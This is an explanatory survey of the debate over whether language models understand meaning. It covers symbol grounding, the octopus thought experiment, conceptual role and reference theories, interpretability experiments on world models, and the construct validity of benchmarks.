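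Unlike Searle, Harnad thought a machine could solve his problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that he raised it only for systems that manipulate symbols by rules, and suggested combining them with neural networks. Not every word needs its own connection to the world. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, suggests that we ground some words through our ability to pick out the things they refer to, using our senses and movements. We can then learn the meanings of other words from definitions, which raises the question of how few grounded words would be enough.

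### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied these worries to language models. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes people use expressions for. Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with an intent it can evoke, and understanding an expression means getting from e to i. This takes more than knowing what the words normally mean. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you have to work out that you should put a hand inside your coat.

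In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to write in similar exchanges. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it produced "You're not going to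 get away with this!"

Their conclusion, that a language model can't learn meaning, rests on three premises:

- Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it.
- A language model's training data contains only form.
- Nobody can work out that relation from form alone, however much of it there is.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the least secure. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but never sees a program run. They argue that it couldn't learn to execute a program. Colleagues objected that the code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should output for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This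 concession is substantial because it means that form can contain information about meaning.

The argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. Bender and Koller exempt models that go on to train on reading tests, because the answer keys tell a model how pieces of text relate in meaning. DeBERTa got its SuperGLUE score after training of this kind, so the argument never ruled out that it had learned some aspects of meaning. (They doubted that such models had learned much, citing BERT's use of shortcuts.)

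### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. Many words, such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", mean something to us without referring to anything we could point at. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make its stamps from clear glass, or make them larger than a house, and we would still recognise them as stamps because people pay for them and attach them to mail to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, in this case payment, letters and delivery.

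Piantadosi and Hill also doubt the third premise. Physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. People's concepts likewise produced the text that models learn from, so a good enough learner may be able to recover some of the relations between those concepts. Piantadosi and Hill think models have already done this in part. They accept that the octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. But people knew a good deal about water before anyone discovered that it was H₂O, and the discovery added to a concept that already had meaning.

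This is persuasive for a word like "treaty" but less so for words about sensations. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) gives the example of "tickle", which people understand by connecting it to a feeling and not just to another word. Knowing how concepts relate also doesn't solve Harnad's dictionary problem. Knowing that stamps go on letters helps you find a stamp only if you can recognise a letter.

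Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they count reference as one optional part of a concept. They also cite an experiment from 2021 in which a few grounded examples were enough to line up a model's concepts with the real ones. If that holds widely, most of the work of learning meaning could happen in text, and Harnad's set of grounded words could be small. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that the statistics of text already contain an implicit grounding. (Checking either claim requires looking inside models.)

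### Words that refer through their history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) agree that meaning requires reference, but they deny that a speaker must have had contact with a thing to refer to it. Suppose ants in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The ants haven't said anything. Now suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads this sentence in a very short article and texts it to you. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, but when he writes "Peano" he still refers to Peano.

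According to a tradition in philosophy called externalism, the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because their word has a history and they rely on experts to know which tree it refers to. The text that a model learns from has the same history, which makes it more than bare form, so the model's words may refer to things the model has no access to.

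For Mandelkern and Linzen, the main question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, and they don't claim to have settled it. A sceptic can say that a model lacks the intention to use "Peano" as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that young children also have no clear idea of a linguistic community, yet we accept that their words refer. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that models are outside our community but that their words refer anyway, because the models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible.

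Even if this reply succeeds, it doesn't show that a model understands words. Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the relation exists. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to elms but can't identify one. Likewise, the octopus's "coconut" may well refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't build the catapult.

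### What true assertions can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the objection about unit tests into mathematics. They imagine a learner that can ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

A(e, e′ | c) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in context c, and 0 otherwise.

The learner can ask any finite number of these questions, and the answers are always true. The answers stand in for the assertions a model might find in an ideal supply of text. The learner has to build a representation of each expression from them. It succeeds if it can use these representations to tell, in every context, whether two expressions have the same value.

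This is always possible in a language where each expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first match. "2 + 6" and "8" get the same number, so the learner can tell that they are equal without knowing what eight is.

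Learning meaning from text can be impossible when values depend on context, as they do for pronouns and for variables in a program. The proof uses small programs that check whether a number *n* is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. The learner has to determine when the check is equivalent to "true", and it must finish its questions before it sees the *n* in the final test. Suppose it asks about numbers up to 1,000 and the check is true every time. M could be infinite, which would make the check always true, or it could be 1,001, which would make the check false for 1,001 and everything above. The same ambiguity remains however large the numbers it asks about.

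The standard is very strict, because a single error in any context counts as failure. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. If *n* has no limit, a person with only the same answers would fail too. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can get some meaning from assertions, but not always all of it, even when the assertions are perfect. They state that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold.

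### Good at language, bad at thinking

The critics who made common sense the test case assumed that nobody can understand ordinary text without it. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) complicates this assumption by dividing linguistic competence in two. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are". Functional competence, which includes common sense, is the ability to use language in the world, and it also requires reasoning, social skills and knowledge of everyday facts.

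They base the division on evidence from the human brain. People with global aphasia have lost nearly all their language, but some can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. People with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are usually orange, even when they see pictures instead of words. Brain scans show that the areas that respond to sentences don't respond to arithmetic or logic.

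Mahowald and colleagues conclude that people wrongly assume that a fluent model must also think well, or that a model that thinks badly must be bad at language. Advising someone to walk to the car wash is an error of common sense, but it isn't evidence that the model's English is poor.

The line between formal and functional competence is hard to draw for word meanings. Mahowald and colleagues count knowing what words mean and how their meanings combine in a sentence as formal, and general knowledge of the things themselves as functional. But people need both kinds of knowledge to tell "pizza with olives" from "pizza with some friends". *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that the distinction needs more justification. Even if adults use separate brain mechanisms for language and thought, it doesn't follow that the two develop separately.

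Mahowald and colleagues described models' functional competence as patchy. That is less true now of common sense in text, since the best models match the average person on SimpleBench. This doesn't contradict their main claim that predicting words was enough for formal competence but probably not for functional competence, which often needed further training. They also accepted that a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text, since people put so much of their knowledge into words.

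### How researchers divide

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers in language processing, found that 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also had images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-based tests could measure understanding, so some researchers apparently think that a model could learn to understand language from text but that such tests couldn't measure its understanding. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed about text-only models, compared with 31% in Europe.

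Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps in this debate. One cites models' scores on tests such as SuperGLUE, and the quality of their writing, as evidence of understanding. The other replies that people have poor intuitions about what statistics can achieve at such a scale, and readily see understanding in anything that talks. In 2022, Mitchell and Krakauer thought that models lacked the kind of concepts people use, which include knowledge of causes. But they also asked whether a vast set of correlations could be a new, nonhuman form of understanding and, if so, whether it would still make sense to call those correlations shortcuts.

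Later surveys have asked about intelligence instead of understanding. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems were intelligent. More than half thought the systems lacked a body, but only 23% considered a body relevant to intelligence. The lack of reasoning was a much more serious objection, since 83% considered reasoning relevant and 59% thought the systems lacked it. The models in question are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the field as split, but it relies on the 2022 survey, so opinion may have changed since then.

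### Adding pictures, ratings and actions

The leading models have trained on more than text, so the octopus no longer represents them well. Bender and Koller allowed that a system could conceivably learn meaning from data that goes beyond form, to the extent that the data represents what people are trying to communicate. How much the additional data matters depends on what kind it is and whose argument one accepts.

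| Premise | Pictures with text | People's ratings of answers | Actions and their results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data contains only form (Bender and Koller) | False for visible things | Partly false, since ratings reflect what people wanted | False for whatever the actions affect |
| Words need a link through senses and movement (Harnad) | Partly met | Not met | Met by a robot, doubtful for software |
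| No program can understand just by running (Searle) | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

Training on pictures removes the octopus's most obvious limitation. A model trained on captioned photographs of coconuts can pick one out, which Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't do. But the link between words and objects may be unreliable, as the low scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense show, and a photograph doesn't show why somebody mentioned a coconut.

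Ratings give a model some of that missing information, because people's preference for one answer over another is evidence about what the question was for. But the evidence is indirect, since a person can approve of instructions for a catapult without building one.

Actions give the most direct evidence. A model that runs a program receives the result, so the Java argument no longer applies to it. If a robot built the catapult, the result would show whether it had understood the instructions. In 2022, Piantadosi and Hill thought that even models trained on pictures couldn't simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings, and didn't know the goals and desires behind people's words. Training through action addresses the first problem more than the second.

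None of this affects Searle's argument. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) explains that, on his view, cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) reports that he also rejects the suggestion that a robot body would help, because the computer inside the robot is still in the position of the room. Anyone who accepts this has to deny that any computer program understands, so it makes no difference that a model learned from text.

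### Is the dispute only about a word?

Some critics think the two sides merely define their terms differently. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows easily from some common definitions of "meaning" but not from others. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) makes a similar point about "understanding". Text is obviously enough if the word means knowledge of structure, but obviously not if it means the ability to act in the world.

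This is partly right, which is why the behavioural, representational and referential senses of understanding need separate answers. But the two sides also make different predictions. Bender and Koller predict that the replies of a system trained only on form will eventually show that it doesn't understand, however much text it was trained on, because people always have new things to say and the system would have to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. Piantadosi and Hill would expect such a system to handle new situations as long as the relations between concepts are enough to work out an answer, and to need only a little grounding to connect its words to things.

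The evidence so far favours Piantadosi and Hill on the first point. GPT-3, which had trained only on text, came close to people's scores on the original Winograd sentences, though it had seen some of them in training. Bender and Koller can reply that a system can score high without understanding meaning if the test tolerates some mistakes. They argued similarly that if models trained only on text came to translate accurately, this would show that translation doesn't require understanding. But someone who explains every success this way is no longer predicting anything. The bear attack is a better test of their view because they said in advance that a text-only system should fail it.

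Searle makes no such prediction, since the answers from his room are perfect by assumption. He and his opponents also disagree about more than the meaning of "understand". He insists that he uses the word in its ordinary sense, as when he says he understands English, and that a computer's understanding is zero, not just partial. No test of behaviour could show that he is wrong. Nor could such a test refute Mandelkern and Linzen's claim about reference, because a word can refer to Peano however little its user knows about him.

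An experiment could test the dispute between the octopus argument and conceptual role theory. Researchers could train one large model on text alone and another on pictures alone, then count how many labelled examples each needs before it can match new words to new objects. If the text-only model needed only a handful, it must already have learned most of what the words mean. Today's leading models can't be used for this comparison because they have trained on both text and pictures.

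## What inside a model would be evidence of understanding?

Good evidence would be an internal record of the situation a text describes, together with proof that the model uses that record to produce its answers. Answers alone can't show that a model has such a record. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) refers to a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that looks up every reply in an enormous table. Its replies could be as good as a person's, and only someone who opened the machine would find the table. Researchers can look inside a language model by recording and changing every number it computes, which nobody can do with a brain.

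### Reading activity and changing it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every word, called activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some property from these numbers, such as whether a chest in a story is empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

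score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. A positive score means "empty". If the probe correctly classifies stories that weren't among those examples, the activations contain the information.

Reading information from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model has worked that information out. The probe may work it out from traces of the words in the activations, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare the results with those from an untrained network. The model may also not use the information. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to a climate model, whose numbers would let an expert locate the jet streams, although nobody would say that the climate model understands them. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that probes had some success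 in reading the state of a described situation from language models, but that a test of the models' own predictions suggested they either lacked this information or didn't use it.

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers change the activations partway through, let the model finish, and see whether its answer changes. If changing the model's representation of the chest to "empty" stops it from writing that someone takes an apple out of the chest, the model was using that information. This is stronger evidence than a probe for the same reason that an experiment is stronger than a correlation. It can still mislead, because a crude edit may disrupt the model or push it towards a particular word. An intervention is therefore most convincing when researchers predict the specific new answer in advance.

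### Beakers and chests

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used both methods on BART and T5, two models that had learned from text alone. In one task, the text lists the contents of several beakers ("the first beaker has 2 green") and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The researchers trained the models further to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to read each beaker's final contents from the activations for the words that first described it. The other task used a text game with rooms, chests and keys.

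| | Beakers, T5 | Text game, T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects with every fact right | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Same, untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Whole situations with every fact right | 14.3% | 53.8% |
| Same, untrained network | 0.4% | 11.3% |

The 75.5% result for beakers is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 62.7% of them. The text game gives clearer evidence that the models kept track of changes, but the probe recovered the whole situation only about half the time, even though most people would find the stories very simple.

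For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts that began identically. One ended with the first beaker being drained, and the other with the second. They took the activations from the first text and replaced the part for the second beaker with the corresponding part from the second text. Both beakers should now count as empty, although neither text described two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was then consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% when the activations came from only one of the texts.

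This rules out the possibility that the probe had found a by-product the model doesn't use. It also counts against the claim that a system can't learn anything about situations from text alone. But Li, Nye and Andreas point out that a few beakers are much simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult. They also couldn't tell whether the models' mistakes came from errors in these internal records.

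### A board the model never saw

The best-known experiment of this type uses Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing black and white discs. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "C5, D6", with no rules or mention of a board.

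The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers trained a second copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second copy's error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02%, so memorised sequences can't explain the result.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, but a slightly more complex one was wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Next they edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour, and compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked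 just as well for boards that can't arise in a legal game and so couldn't have appeared in training.

The complex probe left a doubt, since it might have been working out some of the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by asking the probe a different question. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so they had the probe look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right, up from about 75%. To change a square, they only had to add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations:

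new x = x + αw

where α sets the size of the change. This worked as well as the earlier, more complicated edits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that they learned very similar board features.

Beckmann and Queloz describe later research that found the model works out the board using many narrow rules. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the model track how far the game has progressed and favour moves common at that stage. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the full board was correct. It apparently had a quicker method for nearly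 full boards, though editing that representation still changed its moves late in the game.

These findings count against the idea that the model learned the rules of Othello in the compact form that a person would. The edits still show that the model uses its internal representation of the board, however it was assembled. But a representation built from many local rules may be less reliable in positions that none of the rules fit.

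### Good directions from a bad map?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that tests like the Othello ones are too easy to pass. They imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full.

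A stricter test compares different routes to the same place. If two taxi rides with the same destination have reached the same corner, a model should allow the same onward routes for both. The models tested were trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan's network of 4,580 intersections. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and a probe could usually identify the taxi's location from their internal activations. But on the stricter test, a model trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on random routes scored 0.50.

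Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they randomly added the same number of errors to correct directions, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors didn't seem to explain the distortions. The model trained on shortest routes was also fragile. Replacing just 1% of its turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid rides from 99% to 69%.

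Apart from the probe, all this evidence came from the models' behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-route model. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They then changed the position recorded in the activations to another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the right move from the new position, compared with 8% when they used randomly chosen intersections.

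The model made illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. The activations for thousands of intersections overlap, and when a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the correct intersection becomes weak. The signal for another intersection can then dominate, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there but isn't where the taxi is. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a test with many forced detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%, so losing track of the position probably isn't the whole explanation.

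Vafa and colleagues were therefore probably wrong that this model had no coherent map. Their verdict holds up much better for the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, in which Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections. Behaviour alone couldn't distinguish a model with a bad map from one that has a good map but navigates badly.

The same uncertainty applies to a result Vafa and colleagues got with ordinary chatbots. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about how three people were seated. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 on this stricter test. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its activations to find out why.

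A model can also predict accurately without having learned the underlying principle. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted the paths of planets very well. When the researchers used it to predict the forces on the planets, the results followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravity did not appear in such a model's activations even after training on 20 billion tokens. Good predictions are therefore not enough to show that a model grasps the cause of what it predicts. The model may still have understood something about orbits, since Kepler described their shapes correctly without Newton's law.

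### Putting two facts together

Board games and maps are easier to study than ordinary questions because researchers know the true state at every step. But a few ordinary questions have a clear intermediate step. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a person first thinks of Texas and then of Austin. A model might instead have learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin".

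In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered this question without writing out any reasoning. They found and manipulated an internal step that represented Texas, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin can't be the whole explanation. They also found that when Haiku writes a rhyming poem, it selects possible rhyme words before it starts a line, and these words shape the line.

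A model often reaches an answer by several routes at once. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude names Michael Jordan's sport. Words like "plays" and "sport" make all sports more likely, including football, while Jordan's name makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. The right answer comes from adding the two effects. Only the second route depends on a fact about Jordan, so an answer can be partly informed and partly a guess from the type of question.

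Models are unreliable at combining facts in this way. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* studied questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" and found evidence that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer them without written reasoning, but only once if it writes out the steps. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes failures on the second step to a mismatch between layers, which would explain why the model needs two copies. A model that identifies Bob's mother only in a late layer cannot use a fact about her that is available only in an earlier one. Writing "Bob's mother is Ann" solves the problem because the model then processes "Ann" from the first layer onwards.

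A model can therefore have both facts and still give the wrong answer because one of them is stored in a layer that the computation has already passed. People can also fail to connect two things they know, but not for this reason.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to argue that "does it understand?" is too crude a question. They start from the common philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three grades of understanding according to what the model's internal structure connects.

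The lowest level is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages or pictures of it. The pattern reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its own physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge.

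The next grade is understanding the state of the world, where a model connects one thing with another, such as the bridge with its location in San Francisco. It includes tracking changes, so a model's representation of the Othello board belongs here, as would a record that one of Susan's five friends was ill and then got better.

Principled understanding is the highest grade, and it requires a single procedure that accounts for many facts. The main example is a small network that learned addition on a circle of 113 numbers, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine angles A and B with rules from trigonometry, such as

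cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

A rotation of 126 steps round a circle of 113 ends at step 13, so no separate step is needed for wrapping. The researchers disabled parts of the network to separate this procedure from the memorised sums and track how it replaced them. A lookup table can't explain the result, because the new sums weren't in the training data.

The scheme's strength is that researchers can test the claim behind each grade by intervening on the model. The top grade is its weak point, because a pocket calculator also has one general procedure for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network found its procedure by itself, but their definition concerns what the network's structure does, not how the network learned it. The scheme also doesn't answer Searle, whose rule book could contain all these structures.

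They call a model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised answers, rough shortcuts and general procedures run side by side, and they don't claim that models usually work at the highest grade available to them. For example, when Claude adds 36 and 59, one part estimates that the total is about 92 while another works out that it ends in 5. In tests of logic, researchers found a part that handled the form of an argument correctly, but other parts that reacted to whether the statements were plausible could override it. Finding a good mechanism inside a model therefore doesn't show that the mechanism produced a particular answer.

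### Does the model know that the car has to be there?

Very few researchers have looked inside models as they answer commonsense questions. Tang suggested that models fail questions like the car wash one because they don't activate knowledge they have, but BrainBench measured only answers.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested this explanation in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* on two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used the CORE-100 scenarios, each with and without its unstated obstacle. A linear probe on the activations identified which version the model had read with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS. But the strength of the probe's signal correlated only weakly with which answer the model favoured (0.13 and 0.22).

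For the intervention, they wrote a third version that stated the obstacle. They copied the activations for its last word, at one layer, into the model while it processed the version with the unstated obstacle. In Qwen, the typical odds in favour of the right answer rose from about 4 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1. The same edit had a far smaller effect when there was no obstacle, so it didn't simply push the model towards "drive". In GPT-OSS, the odds stayed at about 1.5 to 1.

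Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that the models have the knowledge but that it doesn't reach the decision. The evidence is fairly good for Qwen, since the rest of the model could use the information once it arrived in a suitable form. For GPT-OSS, the evidence rests mainly on the probe. The two versions of each scenario differ in wording, so the probe may have picked up patterns in how the researchers removed obstacles, much as the classifiers for SNLI picked up patterns in how crowdworkers wrote. The researchers acknowledge that even if GPT-OSS did represent the obstacle, it may have done so in other layers that the edit didn't reach. Results from two fairly small models also can't show why larger ones make the same mistake.

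Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found that models often learned a fact for one task without being able to use it in others, and that different tasks relied on different parts of the model for the same fact. Having the model write out its reasoning helped, partly because doing so brought in parts of the model associated with other tasks. They studied factual knowledge rather than common sense, but if everyday knowledge works the same way, a model could explain that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed and still advise someone to walk there to wash their car.

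## What can a test score prove about understanding, and how could tests be better?

A test score can't prove that a model understands language, but it can be strong evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely a system that understands language is to get the score than a system that doesn't. On a good test, systems that understand language are much more likely to score well than systems that don't.

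### The argument from score to ability

Suppose a model scores 95% on a test of common sense and somebody concludes that it has common sense. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The model answered 95% of the questions correctly.
2. The questions are a fair sample of the situations that call for common sense.
3. A system without common sense couldn't have answered so many of them correctly.
4. Therefore, the model has common sense.

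When a high score misleads, the third premise is usually false. For instance, BERT did well on Niven and Kao's argument questions largely because words like "not" signaled the right answers. The second premise can also be false. For example, hardly any Winograd schemas require reasoning about what one person thinks another believes.

An argument that a low score shows a lack of common sense needs a different third premise, that a system with common sense would have answered most of the questions correctly. This premise is false if the wording, the answer format or errors in the answer key can cause such a system to score low.

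Both arguments are about construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models and define it as how much evidence a score provides for a claim about the ability.

Bayes' rule puts a number on that evidence:

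odds after the test = odds before × P(result | ability) / P(result | no ability)

The table applies it to three imaginary tests.

| Imaginary test | Pass rate with the ability | Pass rate without it | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a fail on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has shortcuts | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | ÷ 4 |
| Has no shortcuts | 90% | 5% | × 18 | ÷ 9.5 |
| Has no shortcuts but an awkward format | 50% | 5% | × 10 | ÷ 1.9 |

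Failing the first test is much better evidence than passing it, as was roughly true of the early commonsense tests. Passing the third is convincing, but failing it means little because half the systems with the ability also fail. The calculation is a simplification, since real abilities come in degrees, but it shows why a test can provide good evidence of an ability when a system passes and poor evidence of its absence when a system fails.

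### Can a benchmark measure language understanding in general?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can be a fair sample of an ability as broad as language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

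They think GLUE is a similar collection. Its makers chose tasks that colleagues had suggested, partly for practical reasons such as licensing, rather than starting from a theory of what understanding requires. GLUE covered only English and largely left out negation and what speakers imply without stating. It also mixed knowledge of English, which carries over from one text to the next, with knowledge of the world, which is open-ended. Yet Microsoft called DeBERTa's score on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

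This is fair criticism of GLUE, but the real problem is the lack of a random sample, not the test's finite size. An opinion poll of 1,000 people can describe a whole country because pollsters know who belongs to the population and can draw from it at random. Nobody can do the same for understanding English, because there is no list of everything it involves. Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks instead test concrete, clearly limited tasks, for which a fair sample is much more feasible.

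### What benchmark makers check

To find out how often benchmark makers deal with these problems, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the paper did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
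| Chose at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even the 53.4% is a generous count, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. Of the definitions, 47.8% were of something researchers define in conflicting ways. These counts are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that never appeared at these conferences, such as those that companies publish themselves.

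Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, although models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They are more doubtful that the same score measures logical reasoning, a claim that needs additional evidence.

Researchers can also check validity from the scores themselves. If two tests both measure reasoning, they should rank models in much the same order, and a test of knowledge should rank them somewhat differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. The rankings from reasoning tests matched those from knowledge tests about as well as they matched one another. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared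 answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

One test meant to measure social bias resembled the reasoning tests more than it resembled the other bias tests. In a typical item, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

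The overlap between reasoning and knowledge doesn't prove that they are the same ability. In a school with pupils aged five to fifteen, reading scores and running speeds rise together because older children are better at both. Models likewise differ in overall quality, which can raise both scores, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove this effect. But their result means a high rank on a reasoning benchmark isn't by itself evidence of reasoning in particular. A test of common sense would need to show that its scores reflect more than general ability and familiarity with the format.

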